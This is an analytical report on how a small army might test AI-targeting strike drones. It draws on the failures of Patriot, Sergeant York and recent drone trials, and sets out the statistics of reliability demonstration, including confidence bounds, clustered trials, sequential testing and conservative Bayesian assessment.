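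After Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Each tick therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second, and after an hour the error was 0.0034 seconds. Against a target as fast as a Scud, GAO's figures work out at

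$$\text{shift of the range gate} \approx 6.9\ \text{metres} \times \text{hours of continuous running}$$

Patriot lost its target once the range gate had shifted by half its width, or about 137 metres, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by about 687 metres.

The first evidence came from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to use the recorders because they feared they might shut the system down. On 11 February the army's project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but GAO found that officials never worked this out. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time.

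The office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Five days later it warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Testers could have found the fault earlier by leaving one battery switched on for a day and then having it track a fast target. Until the new software arrived, crews could have restarted the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A working clock would not have guaranteed an interception, so the 28 soldiers might still have died.

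### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

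The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent.

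Two identification checks that might have saved the aircraft were unavailable. Its transponder, a radio that answers coded challenges from friendly forces, did not respond. The board thought the transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

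US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The board's list is more useful to a tester because it also includes loose classification criteria, which put every friendly aircraft with a dead transponder at risk, not just one.

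*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the F/A-18 was lost in a different way. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

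The army had evidence of these weaknesses long before the war. The Defense Science Board reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley reports that operational tests after 1991 had produced some of the same kinds of incident. He warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode, but the army later reduced its crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army conceded that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

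Too little testing only partly explains the 2003 deaths, because the army had already paid for much of the evidence and did not act on it.

Ordinary flying in a trial would probably not have reproduced the accidents, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down only about one in every 20,000. Testers could instead have flown a friendly aircraft down a normal approach path with its transponder off, in front of a crew who had not been told what to expect. That would have taken some flying hours, and it would have tested the operators together with the machine. The two inquiries' proposed remedies included safe corridors for returning aircraft and an identification check after every take-off. These two measures did not require a new weapon, though neither inquiry gave a price for them.

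Hawley writes that the army later accepted that the system is not always right, and changed its training. But similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The Sergeant York, cancelled after testing

Testing did stop the Sergeant York, but only after the US Army had started buying it. The vehicle had twin 40-millimetre guns, aimed by radar and computer, to protect front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion and to have the first in service within six and a half years. To save time, it put off much of the testing until after production had begun. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) lists cold weather, durability and electromagnetic interference among the postponed subjects. The army thought the risk acceptable because the builders had to use components already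 proven in other weapons.

The contract added to the pressure. It gave the army options to buy more guns at fixed prices, each tied to a calendar date rather than a test result. Officials who waited for better evidence would have lost a good price.

In tests that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications examined. The first realistic operational test ended a month later, in the fourth year of production. In that test, helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and destroyed the forces it was protecting. The army required the gun to be available 90 per cent of the time, but it was available for no more than 64 per cent. Army testers estimated that the figure would have been 33 per cent if they had counted time spent waiting for spares and paperwork.

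The evaluators disagreed about what the results meant. The army had decided beforehand that the gun would pass if friendly losses were 27 to 36 per cent lower than with the older Vulcan gun. One army team doubted that 51 varied trials could settle this. It gave more weight to the 1,200-odd opportunities the gun had to engage an aircraft, and concluded that the gun had been ineffective. A second army agency discarded the trials in which it judged the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had passed. The Pentagon's new operational test office found in the same data only a marginal improvement over the Vulcan. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted that view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, by which time the army had received 64 guns.

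The army's under secretary, James Ambrose, thought the test was unfair. He told Stars and Stripes (1985) that a gun with a range of four kilometres could hardly hit helicopters at six, and the army argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance over the cloudy, hilly country of Europe. Pentagon officials replied that helicopters at six kilometres were the current threat. Ambrose had a point, since the result depended on an assumption about the enemy, but that assumption did not explain the gun's poor availability. The small army could avoid a similar quarrel by agreeing with its supplier before the trials how far away and how well hidden the targets will be.

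The programme had cost $1.8 billion by the time it ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*, and cancelling it saved a further $3 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1986) later reported that closing the contracts was expected to cost almost $200 million more. The army had ordered its first 146 guns, at target prices totalling $789 million, before any realistic operational test. Testing before ordering would have delayed production, but the fast schedule failed anyway. By 1985 the army expected to need ten years to get the gun into service.

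Under its warranty, Ford Aerospace, which built the gun, had to pay to correct any failure to meet the contract specifications, but the warranty did not cover performance in operational tests. If the small army's contract guarantees only a hit rate on the supplier's own range, the supplier will owe nothing when the drone fails at the front.

### Drones and drone boats, 2025 and 2026

Recent failures involved systems more like the small army's purchase, but the evidence for them is weaker because most of it comes from leaked documents and unnamed officials. Most of these failures also happened in trials, where developers expect some.

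In October 2025 the German army compared competing strike drones with onboard AI from two German companies, Helsing and Stark, at its Munster training area. According to UNITED24 Media, Helsing's HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches, while Stark's Virtus missed twice.

A German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November, which Bloomberg obtained, gave a much worse picture of the HX-2. According to the Kyiv Post's account of the document, only 25 per cent of the drones were able to launch when Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested them at the front. The drones also lacked three promised AI components, which were meant to guide them towards the target, find it by camera and steer the final approach. Ukraine paused further orders, according to *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026).

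Helsing disputed this, objecting that Bloomberg had relied on an unverified internal document, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. The company also denied reports of trouble with the launch catapult and said troops had already used many of the delivered drones at the front, according to Zona Militar. The German ministry said that nobody had reviewed and approved the presentation.

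Even if the presentation was accurate, it did not show that a learned component had made a mistake. A drone that never leaves its catapult has a mechanical or integration fault, and missing software has not been tested. The two sets of results are also compatible, because the Munster figure counts hits only among drones that had launched. As with the torpedo, early faults prevent testers from seeing later ones. If only a quarter of the small army's drones launched, its 40 planned flights would give it ten chances to observe the recogniser.

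The HX-2's later results were better. In 2026 the US Army flew it 17 times under jamming in Lithuania and recorded 15 hits and two near misses, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. It also passed German trials with live warheads in mid-November. Germany's firm orders so far cover only qualification, the testing a weapon must pass before series production, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). A small army could also ask to commit only to qualification at first.

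Stark's Virtus drone also did badly in autumn 2025. A person speaking off the record told Resilience Media, for *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, that the company took four drones to a British Army exercise in Kenya and launched two, and that both missed "considerably". One battery caught fire. The Spectator reported no hits in four attempts across the British and German trials, and said one drone lost control and crashed into woodland.

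Stark told Militarnyi, in *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. It also said it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it tested. That is a reasonable defence of developmental testing, where a crash is cheap and teaches engineers something, but a buyer still needs to know how often the version on offer crashes. The published accounts do not establish whether the recogniser, the guidance, the airframe or the operator caused the misses.

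Germany nevertheless awarded Stark a contract worth an initial €269 million, which could grow to €2.86 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post. Virtus passed its own live-warhead trials in August 2026, and Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the army expected the first deliveries of both drones by the end of the year. If the army had rejected Virtus after its two misses in Kenya, it would have turned down a drone that passed these trials less than a year later.

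In the United States, many of the reports concern Anduril, a large company that makes military drones and Lattice, the software that controls them. The table draws on Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, DroneXL (2025) and RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. The last row comes from Reuters (2025), which obtained videos of the collision.

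| System | What happened | Maker's reply, where reported | Part at fault, as far as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altius drones in Ukraine, to 2024 | Lost communications under Russian jamming and missed targets; Ukraine's security service stopped using them | The drones struck a significant number of Russian targets | Radio link |
| Ghost X helicopter drone, Germany, January 2025 | Fell out of control during army training | A rotor malfunctioned and Anduril has fixed it | Rotor; an army officer also wanted better power management in extreme cold |
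| Drone boats running Lattice, California, May 2025 | Lost control and went into fail-safe mode during a navy exercise | | Not identified |
| Altius drones, US Air Force tests, November 2025 | One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground; another spiralled down | Anduril answered with wider context on its development work | Not identified |
| Saronic and BlackSea drone boats, California, July 2025 | One boat stalled, and the other ran into it and vaulted over its deck | | Software, not further identified |

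None of these reports identifies a learned component as the cause. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does list the collision in its database of AI incidents. The machine-written summary in its entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), attributes the collision to AI because the boats steer themselves. But a "software glitch" could equally be in hand-written code that passes messages between a boat and its controllers. Testers who blame the AI for every failure in a vehicle that uses it may retrain a recogniser when the actual problem is the radio.

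The Pentagon's Maven targeting system, a decision aid, had a clearer shortfall in recognition. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has since closed. US forces have meanwhile used Maven in a war, where it helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The small army could make the same comparison between people and machine in an afternoon, with a few hundred withheld images and some experienced soldiers.

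### The weapons missing from this list

Historians and auditors study weapons that fail, so case histories are a biased sample. These histories show how often a failed weapon had missed an important test, but a buyer needs to know how often weapons that miss such a test go on to fail. Working that out would also require a count of the weapons that skipped the test and worked.

GAO's study of the Sergeant York also covers the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the US Army bought by a similar fast route. It was in service just over six years after the programme began, only four months late. Among the reasons GAO gave were that the rocket launcher was a simpler weapon, which did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones, and that its schedule included a second operational test before full production. The small army's drone is more like the Sergeant York in that it has to pick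 out individual vehicles that may be moving.

The missing tests would also have cost more than it seems in hindsight. Leaving a Patriot switched on for a day costs little, but nobody knew beforehand that running time needed checking. An army that wanted to be safe would have had to pay for that test and for hundreds of others that would have found nothing.

In the Mark 14 case and both Patriot cases, people working with the weapon saw signs of trouble well before the responsible office dealt with it, and the office explained the signs away or did not act on them. Lockwood's net and Israel's data recorders were cheap. Putting a recorder in every drone and requiring an officer to answer each fault report in writing would cost a small army far less than another season of trials.

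Kane and Chaudhry use Patriot as a warning about language models, which they call neither mature nor narrow. The comparison works well for operators, since people can trust a learned system too readily for the same reasons they trusted Patriot. It is weaker for technical faults. The torpedo was mechanical, and Patriot in these wars followed rules that engineers had written. Once engineers had found the heavy firing pin or the inexact clock, they could explain the failure, correct it and expect the correction to work in every copy. If the small army's recogniser mistakes a tractor for a tank, there may be no single part to replace, and retraining it on more pictures of tractors could make it worse at something else.

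## How much confidence can a few trials give?

Testers cannot trace a learned recogniser's mistakes to a part they can inspect, so they must judge it largely by counting successes and failures. A small count can mislead, because luck may make a poor drone look good or a good one look poor. Statisticians allow for this with a confidence bound, which is the lowest reliability still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. Reliability here means the share of flights that would succeed if the army could fly the drone indefinitely in the same mix of conditions.

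### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the drone's true reliability is $R$ and no flight affects another. The chance of two successes in a row is $R \times R$, and the chance of $n$ in a row is $R^n$. A drone that is 90 per cent reliable has a 35 per cent chance of ten successful flights in a row, but less than a 5 per cent chance of 29. An army that sees 29 successes in 29 flights can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the drone is more than 90 per cent reliable, meaning that a drone with 90 per cent reliability or less would produce this result less than one time in twenty.

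To show a reliability of at least $R$ with confidence $C$, the army needs enough clean flights to make $R^n$ no larger than $1-C$. Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the army needs 29 clean flights to show 90 per cent reliability, 299 to show 99 per cent and 2,995 to show 99.9 per cent. Each extra nine requires about ten times as many flights. As a shortcut for high reliabilities, the failure rate after $n$ clean trials is at most about $3/n$. The international road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to self-driving functions, using kilometres instead of flights. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the calculation is justified only if the test drives sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous situations.

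The rule also works backwards. After 40 clean flights, the lower bound is $0.05^{1/40}$, or 92.8 per cent.

That figure means little without its confidence level. According to a technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), any test result fits infinitely many pairs of reliability and confidence. The table shows some of these pairs for two test records with no failures.

| Confidence | Reliability shown by 5 clean flights | Reliability shown by 40 clean flights |
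|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 72% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 63% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 55% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 40% | 89.1% |

A supplier with 40 clean flights could advertise "98 per cent reliability" without mentioning that the confidence was 50 per cent. The small army should set the confidence level and define a successful flight in the contract.

### What a miss costs

If the drone fails $k$ times in $n$ flights, the bound is the value of $R$ at which a result that good or better would have only a 5 per cent chance:

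$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure in 40 flights lowers the bound from 92.8 to 88.7 per cent, and two failures lower it to about 85 per cent. To show 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, the army needs 29 flights with no failures, 46 with one or 61 with two, so it cannot make that claim if even one of its 40 flights fails.

A strict test also rejects good drones. A drone with a true reliability of 95 per cent, comfortably better than the army requires, has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 flights without a miss. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of a manual published by Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, tells planners to agree both risks before the test. A small army that considers only the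 consumer's risk may reject the best drone it can afford.

The army could accept less confidence. A rule that allows one miss in 40 flights shows 90 per cent reliability with 92 per cent confidence, and a drone that is 95 per cent reliable would pass 40 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. Larger forces face the same problem. The US National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found that the sample sizes needed for the usual levels of confidence are typically unaffordable in operational tests of most complicated systems. The council gave 80 per cent as the typical confidence level for such tests and, in one example, doubted that small samples could support even that.

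### Dividing the flights

The 92.8 per cent figure applies to the mix of conditions in which the army flew. Suppose the army flew five of the 40 flights in each of eight conditions, such as snow, dusk and light jamming. If the drone passes all 40, the army can claim 92.8 per cent for an equal mix of the eight conditions, but only 55 per cent for snow alone. A drone that fails in three out of ten snow flights has a 17 per cent chance of passing all five.

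The army would also be making eight separate claims, each with up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 34 per cent. Five flights will not provide strong evidence, however the army chooses the eight conditions. No bound covers a condition that the army never flew in. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data.

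Rare faults are a problem even if the army keeps all its flights together. A fault that strikes once in 100 flights has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

of appearing in the trials. If the trials use up 40 drones and the army later launches the other 260, the same fault has a 93 per cent chance of appearing in the war. On average it would strike between two and three times.

### Ten flights in one day

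All these figures assume that the flights are independent. But flights on the same day share the haze, the ground crew, the parked tank and perhaps a mistake in setting up the camera. If the recogniser handles the first flight well, it will probably handle the second well too, so the second flight adds less information than an independent one would.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects reasons why software failures cluster. A system may enter a region of inputs that it handles badly and stay there. One failure may also corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely, or its surroundings may be getting harder to handle. All three could happen to a drone flying towards a tree line in fading light.

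Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect. If the army makes $m$ flights a day, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two flights on the same day, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective flights} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, each flight counts in full. When it is 1, every flight on a given day has the same result, so a day counts as one flight. A value of 0.2 is fairly moderate. If a drone fails one flight in ten overall, then after one failure, another flight on the same day has a 28 per cent chance of failing.

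With ten flights a day and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 2.8, so 40 flights give about as much information as 14 independent ones. The table shows what the army gains by spreading the same 40 flights over more days, assuming all are clean.

| Schedule | Effective flights | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day for 4 days | 14 | 81% |
| 5 a day for 8 days | 22 | 87% |
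| 2 a day for 20 days | 33 | 91% |
| 1 a day for 40 days | 40 | 93% |

These bounds are approximate, because the design effect strictly describes the uncertainty of an average. The value of $\rho$ is also a guess, because the army would estimate it from how failures cluster, and a clean record has none. The army could borrow a value from earlier trials of similar equipment, or calculate the bound for several values and report the range.

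The same correction applies to anything else the flights share. If all 40 attack the same tank, and the correlation between any two outcomes is again 0.2, they provide less evidence than five independent flights. Moving the tank, repainting it or borrowing a different one may add more evidence than another day of flying.

### Stopping early

The army can decide during testing whether to make all 40 flights. It can use sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The tester updates a running score after every trial and stops when the score crosses a limit. SARS's manual shows this as a chart of failures against trials, with regions marked accept, continue and reject.

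To use Wald's method, the army first describes a good drone and a bad one. Say that a good drone fails 2 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent. The score starts at 1. After each flight, the army multiplies it by how much more likely that result would be from a bad drone than from a good one:

$$\text{success: } \frac{0.90}{0.98}\approx 0.918 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.10}{0.02}=5$$

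The limits come from the two risks. If the army will tolerate a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a good drone ($\alpha$) and a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad one ($\beta$), Wald's approximate limits are

$$\text{accept below } \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\approx 0.056 \qquad\qquad \text{reject above } \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=9.5$$

The army can then accept the drone after 34 flights without a failure. It rejects the drone if a second failure occurs by the 13th flight. Acceptance takes five more flights than under the zero-failure rule, but under that rule the army would reject this good drone 44 per cent of the time.

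Most of the saving comes when the drones are unreliable. If the true failure rate is 30 per cent, the second failure comes on about the seventh flight on average, and the army can usually stop there. That would leave it with 33 drones, worth €1.3 million, for testing a competitor's model or a corrected version.

After a single failure, however, it takes 53 successes to bring the score below the lower limit, which is more than the army can afford. The army therefore has to decide beforehand what to do if the test has not reached a decision by flight 40. Stopping there changes both risks, so a statistician should recalculate them. There is still no agreed rule for when to stop testing learned systems in general. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists stopping rules among the open questions in testing self-driving cars.

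Stopping whenever the results look good is not sequential testing, and it raises the risk of accepting an unreliable system. Suppose the army wants 29 clean flights in a row and restarts the count after each failure, attributing the failure to a loose cable. A drone that succeeds on exactly 90 per cent of flights would then have about a 10 per cent chance of passing within 40 flights, double the risk the army thought it was taking. If engineers change the drone after a failure, the earlier flights tested a different product, which is why SARS requires a fixed build standard throughout a demonstration test.

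### Starting from a belief

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95 per cent confidence bound means a system that is not good enough would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean test record. A general deciding whether to field a drone probably wants to know how likely it is to be good enough, but the bound does not mean that this chance is 95 per cent.

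Bayesian inference provides it, but the army must first state what it believed before the trials. This prior is a weight for every possible reliability. The results then shift the weights:

$$p(R \mid \text{results}) \;\propto\; p(R)\times R^{\text{successes}}(1-R)^{\text{failures}}$$

With few trials, the choice of prior strongly affects the answer. Suppose all 40 flights are clean. If the army began by treating every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, it can be 95 per cent sure that the true figure is above 93.0 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express very little knowledge, gives 95.3 per cent. A sceptical prior that averages 80 per cent and counts as much as ten flights gives 90.7 per cent. After 400 clean flights, all three figures would lie between 98.8 and 99.5 per cent, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

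Bayesian inference also gives predictions that a commander can use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then watches a program run for some period without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again. With the first of the three priors above, the chance that the next $m$ flights are also clean after $n$ clean ones is

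$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 40 clean flights, then, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 41.

### A deliberately pessimistic prior

Any single prior is easy to attack, because nobody at the small army has an opinion about every possible reliability between 0 and 100 per cent. In conservative Bayesian inference, the test officer states only one belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 50 per cent sure that this drone fails no more than 2 per cent of the time." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and reports that conclusion.

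For a clean record, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior has only two points. It puts all of the officer's confidence, $\theta$, on a drone that only just meets the goal $\varepsilon$, and all of the doubt on a drone that only just fails the requirement $p$. The army's confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

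The table applies this to the drone, with a goal of 2 per cent failures and a requirement of 10 per cent.

| Officer's confidence in the goal before the trials | Confidence in the requirement after 40 clean flights | Clean flights needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 61 |
| 50% | 97% | 35 |
| 90% | 99.6% | 9 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern at a much larger scale. By a classical calculation, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. By Zhao and colleagues' method, the distance is 69 million miles if the assessor is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer, and 476 million if only 10 per cent sure.

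The nine-flight row is only as reliable as the officer's reasons for the 90 per cent belief, which must come from earlier tests, simulations or the design of the drone. Zhao and colleagues justify strong beliefs partly by pointing to simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means, but a neural network that recognises tanks is not such a subsystem. The method also cannot support a failure rate below 2 per cent, however many flights are completed without failure, because the officer's stated belief gives no grounds for one.

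Under this method, a single failure can greatly reduce confidence. Suppose the officer who began at 50 per cent also accepts that the drone might fail as rarely as once in 1,000 flights. One failure in 40 then cuts the army's confidence that the drone meets the requirement from 97 to 37 per cent. The least favourable prior now places the officer's confidence on an almost perfect drone, which would hardly ever fail in 40 flights, so the failure is more likely to have come from a bad one. This seems harsh, and the officer could soften it with evidence that rules out such a low failure rate.

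The worst prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the lowest chance that a system will survive its next few uses. For the officer who began at 50 per cent, 40 clean flights guarantee at least a 77 per cent chance that the next ten drones all work. The worst prior here puts the officer's doubt on a failure rate of just under 5 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent in the previous calculation. A drone that bad could pass 40 trials by luck and then fail within ten launches. An assessor who reused the 10 per cent figure would overstate the guaranteed chance of success while believing the estimate was cautious.

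Failure-free tests can even lower the army's confidence in a system if the army doubts the tests. Salako and Zhao showed this for software whose tests may be correlated. In their examples, confidence that the software meets a required failure rate rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls because the tests may be easier than real use or the testers may be missing errors.

A simple version for the drone has three possibilities. Before the trials, the officer gives a 50 per cent chance to a good drone that fails 2 per cent of the time and a 40 per cent chance to a bad one that fails 10 per cent of the time. The remaining 10 per cent goes to a bad drone on a range so easy that it never fails there. After 40 clean flights, the chance that the drone is good rises to 68 per cent. After 100, it falls to 40 per cent, because even a good drone would probably have failed at least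 once by then. The officer would do better to make the later flights harder than to add more easy ones.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot show the reliability that engineers want from the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, so its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. A single failure would also be weak evidence. Butler and Finelli needed three failures to bring both the producer's and the consumer's risk down to a few per cent, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

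They then ruled out two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In a NASA experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate only after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

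The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If failures were independent, three versions that each failed once in 10,000 hours would have two fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone. An army that fits two recognisers to its drone should expect both to fail on the same tank under netting.

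Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian inference. Suppose engineers run a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. In Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the engineers had to believe almost exactly that before the test began. The supplier's record doesn't help much either. If a development method has produced ten excellent products out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next one is excellent is 11 in 12. The remaining doubt, about 8 per cent, is far greater than one in a billion.

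Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had not set a numerical limit on the failure rates testing can support, although some engineers had taken these papers to mean that it can never support a rate better than about one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and the money available. Faster computers had already moved it by making huge numbers of simulated tests practical, although it is then uncertain whether the simulated tests are accurate. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

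Experts disagree more sharply about whether to use probabilities for design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think such figures are unobtainable and invite self-deception. They answer that people who disagree about which practices make a system safer are already disagreeing about probabilities. A number is also useful to a small army because someone can check it. A commander can ask how many flights support a claim of "92.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence", but "thoroughly tested" is harder to check in this way.

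### Missing a tank and striking a tractor

The 1993 arguments matter less for a cheap munition. Butler and Finelli call anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours "low reliability", and a drone that is allowed to miss one time in ten falls well within that category. The army can show that level with 29 clean flights. If the drone turns out slightly worse, the army can send two at each target. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protecting users from the enemy takes sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs that are least likely to go wrong.

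That trade does not protect civilians, such as a farmer on a tractor. The army's lawyers may require that the drone never strike a protected target, such as a civilian vehicle or an ambulance. No amount of testing can prove that it never will, so the army has to set a numerical limit that it can test. If the limit is one wrongful strike in 1,000 encounters with a civilian vehicle, the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 test encounters with no wrongful strikes. At one drone per encounter, that would cost about €120 million, ten times the price of the whole purchase. Testing to a limit of one in 10,000 would cost about €1.2 billion.

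There are also fewer encounters with civilian vehicles than there are flights. A flight over a field containing only a tank doesn't test whether the drone would strike a tractor. If the drone sees a civilian vehicle on only ten of its 40 flights and ignores it every time, the army cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the drone would strike one civilian vehicle in four.

The test log therefore has to record missed tanks and wrongful strikes separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show that a self-driving car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

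The army can collect encounters much more cheaply by showing the recogniser images of civilian vehicles from its independent test dataset. This tests only the recogniser, not the whole drone, and the design effect can be large. Suppose a camera team films 30 tractors and takes 100 frames from each film, and the recogniser gets all 3,000 images right. If the correlation between frames from the same film is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the 3,000 images are worth about 59 independent ones. They would support a limit of one wrongful identification in 20, whereas 3,000 independent images would support a limit of one in 1,000. If the team instead filmed 300 tractors and kept ten frames of each, the images would be worth about 545 independent ones at the same correlation.

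## Which tests should a small budget buy first?

The small army can use its 40 flights to estimate how often the drone fails in ordinary use or to find out what makes it fail, but a flight that is good for one purpose is usually bad for the other. To estimate a failure rate, testers need representative flights, in which each condition occurs about as often as it will in service. If they want to find faults, they should fly in the conditions where they expect trouble.

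### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Suppose the army expects one mission in 20 to be against a vehicle under netting in snow, and the drone misses 60 per cent of these targets. If the army draws 40 test flights at random from the expected mix of missions, there is a 30 per cent chance that it never sees this failure. So it looks for likely failures deliberately, and makes half its flights against netted vehicles in snow.

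| Condition | Flights | Failures | Expected share of missions | Share in a winter war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, open ground | 10 | 0 | 80% | 45% |
| Low sun | 10 | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Snow and netting | 20 | 12 | 5% | 40% |

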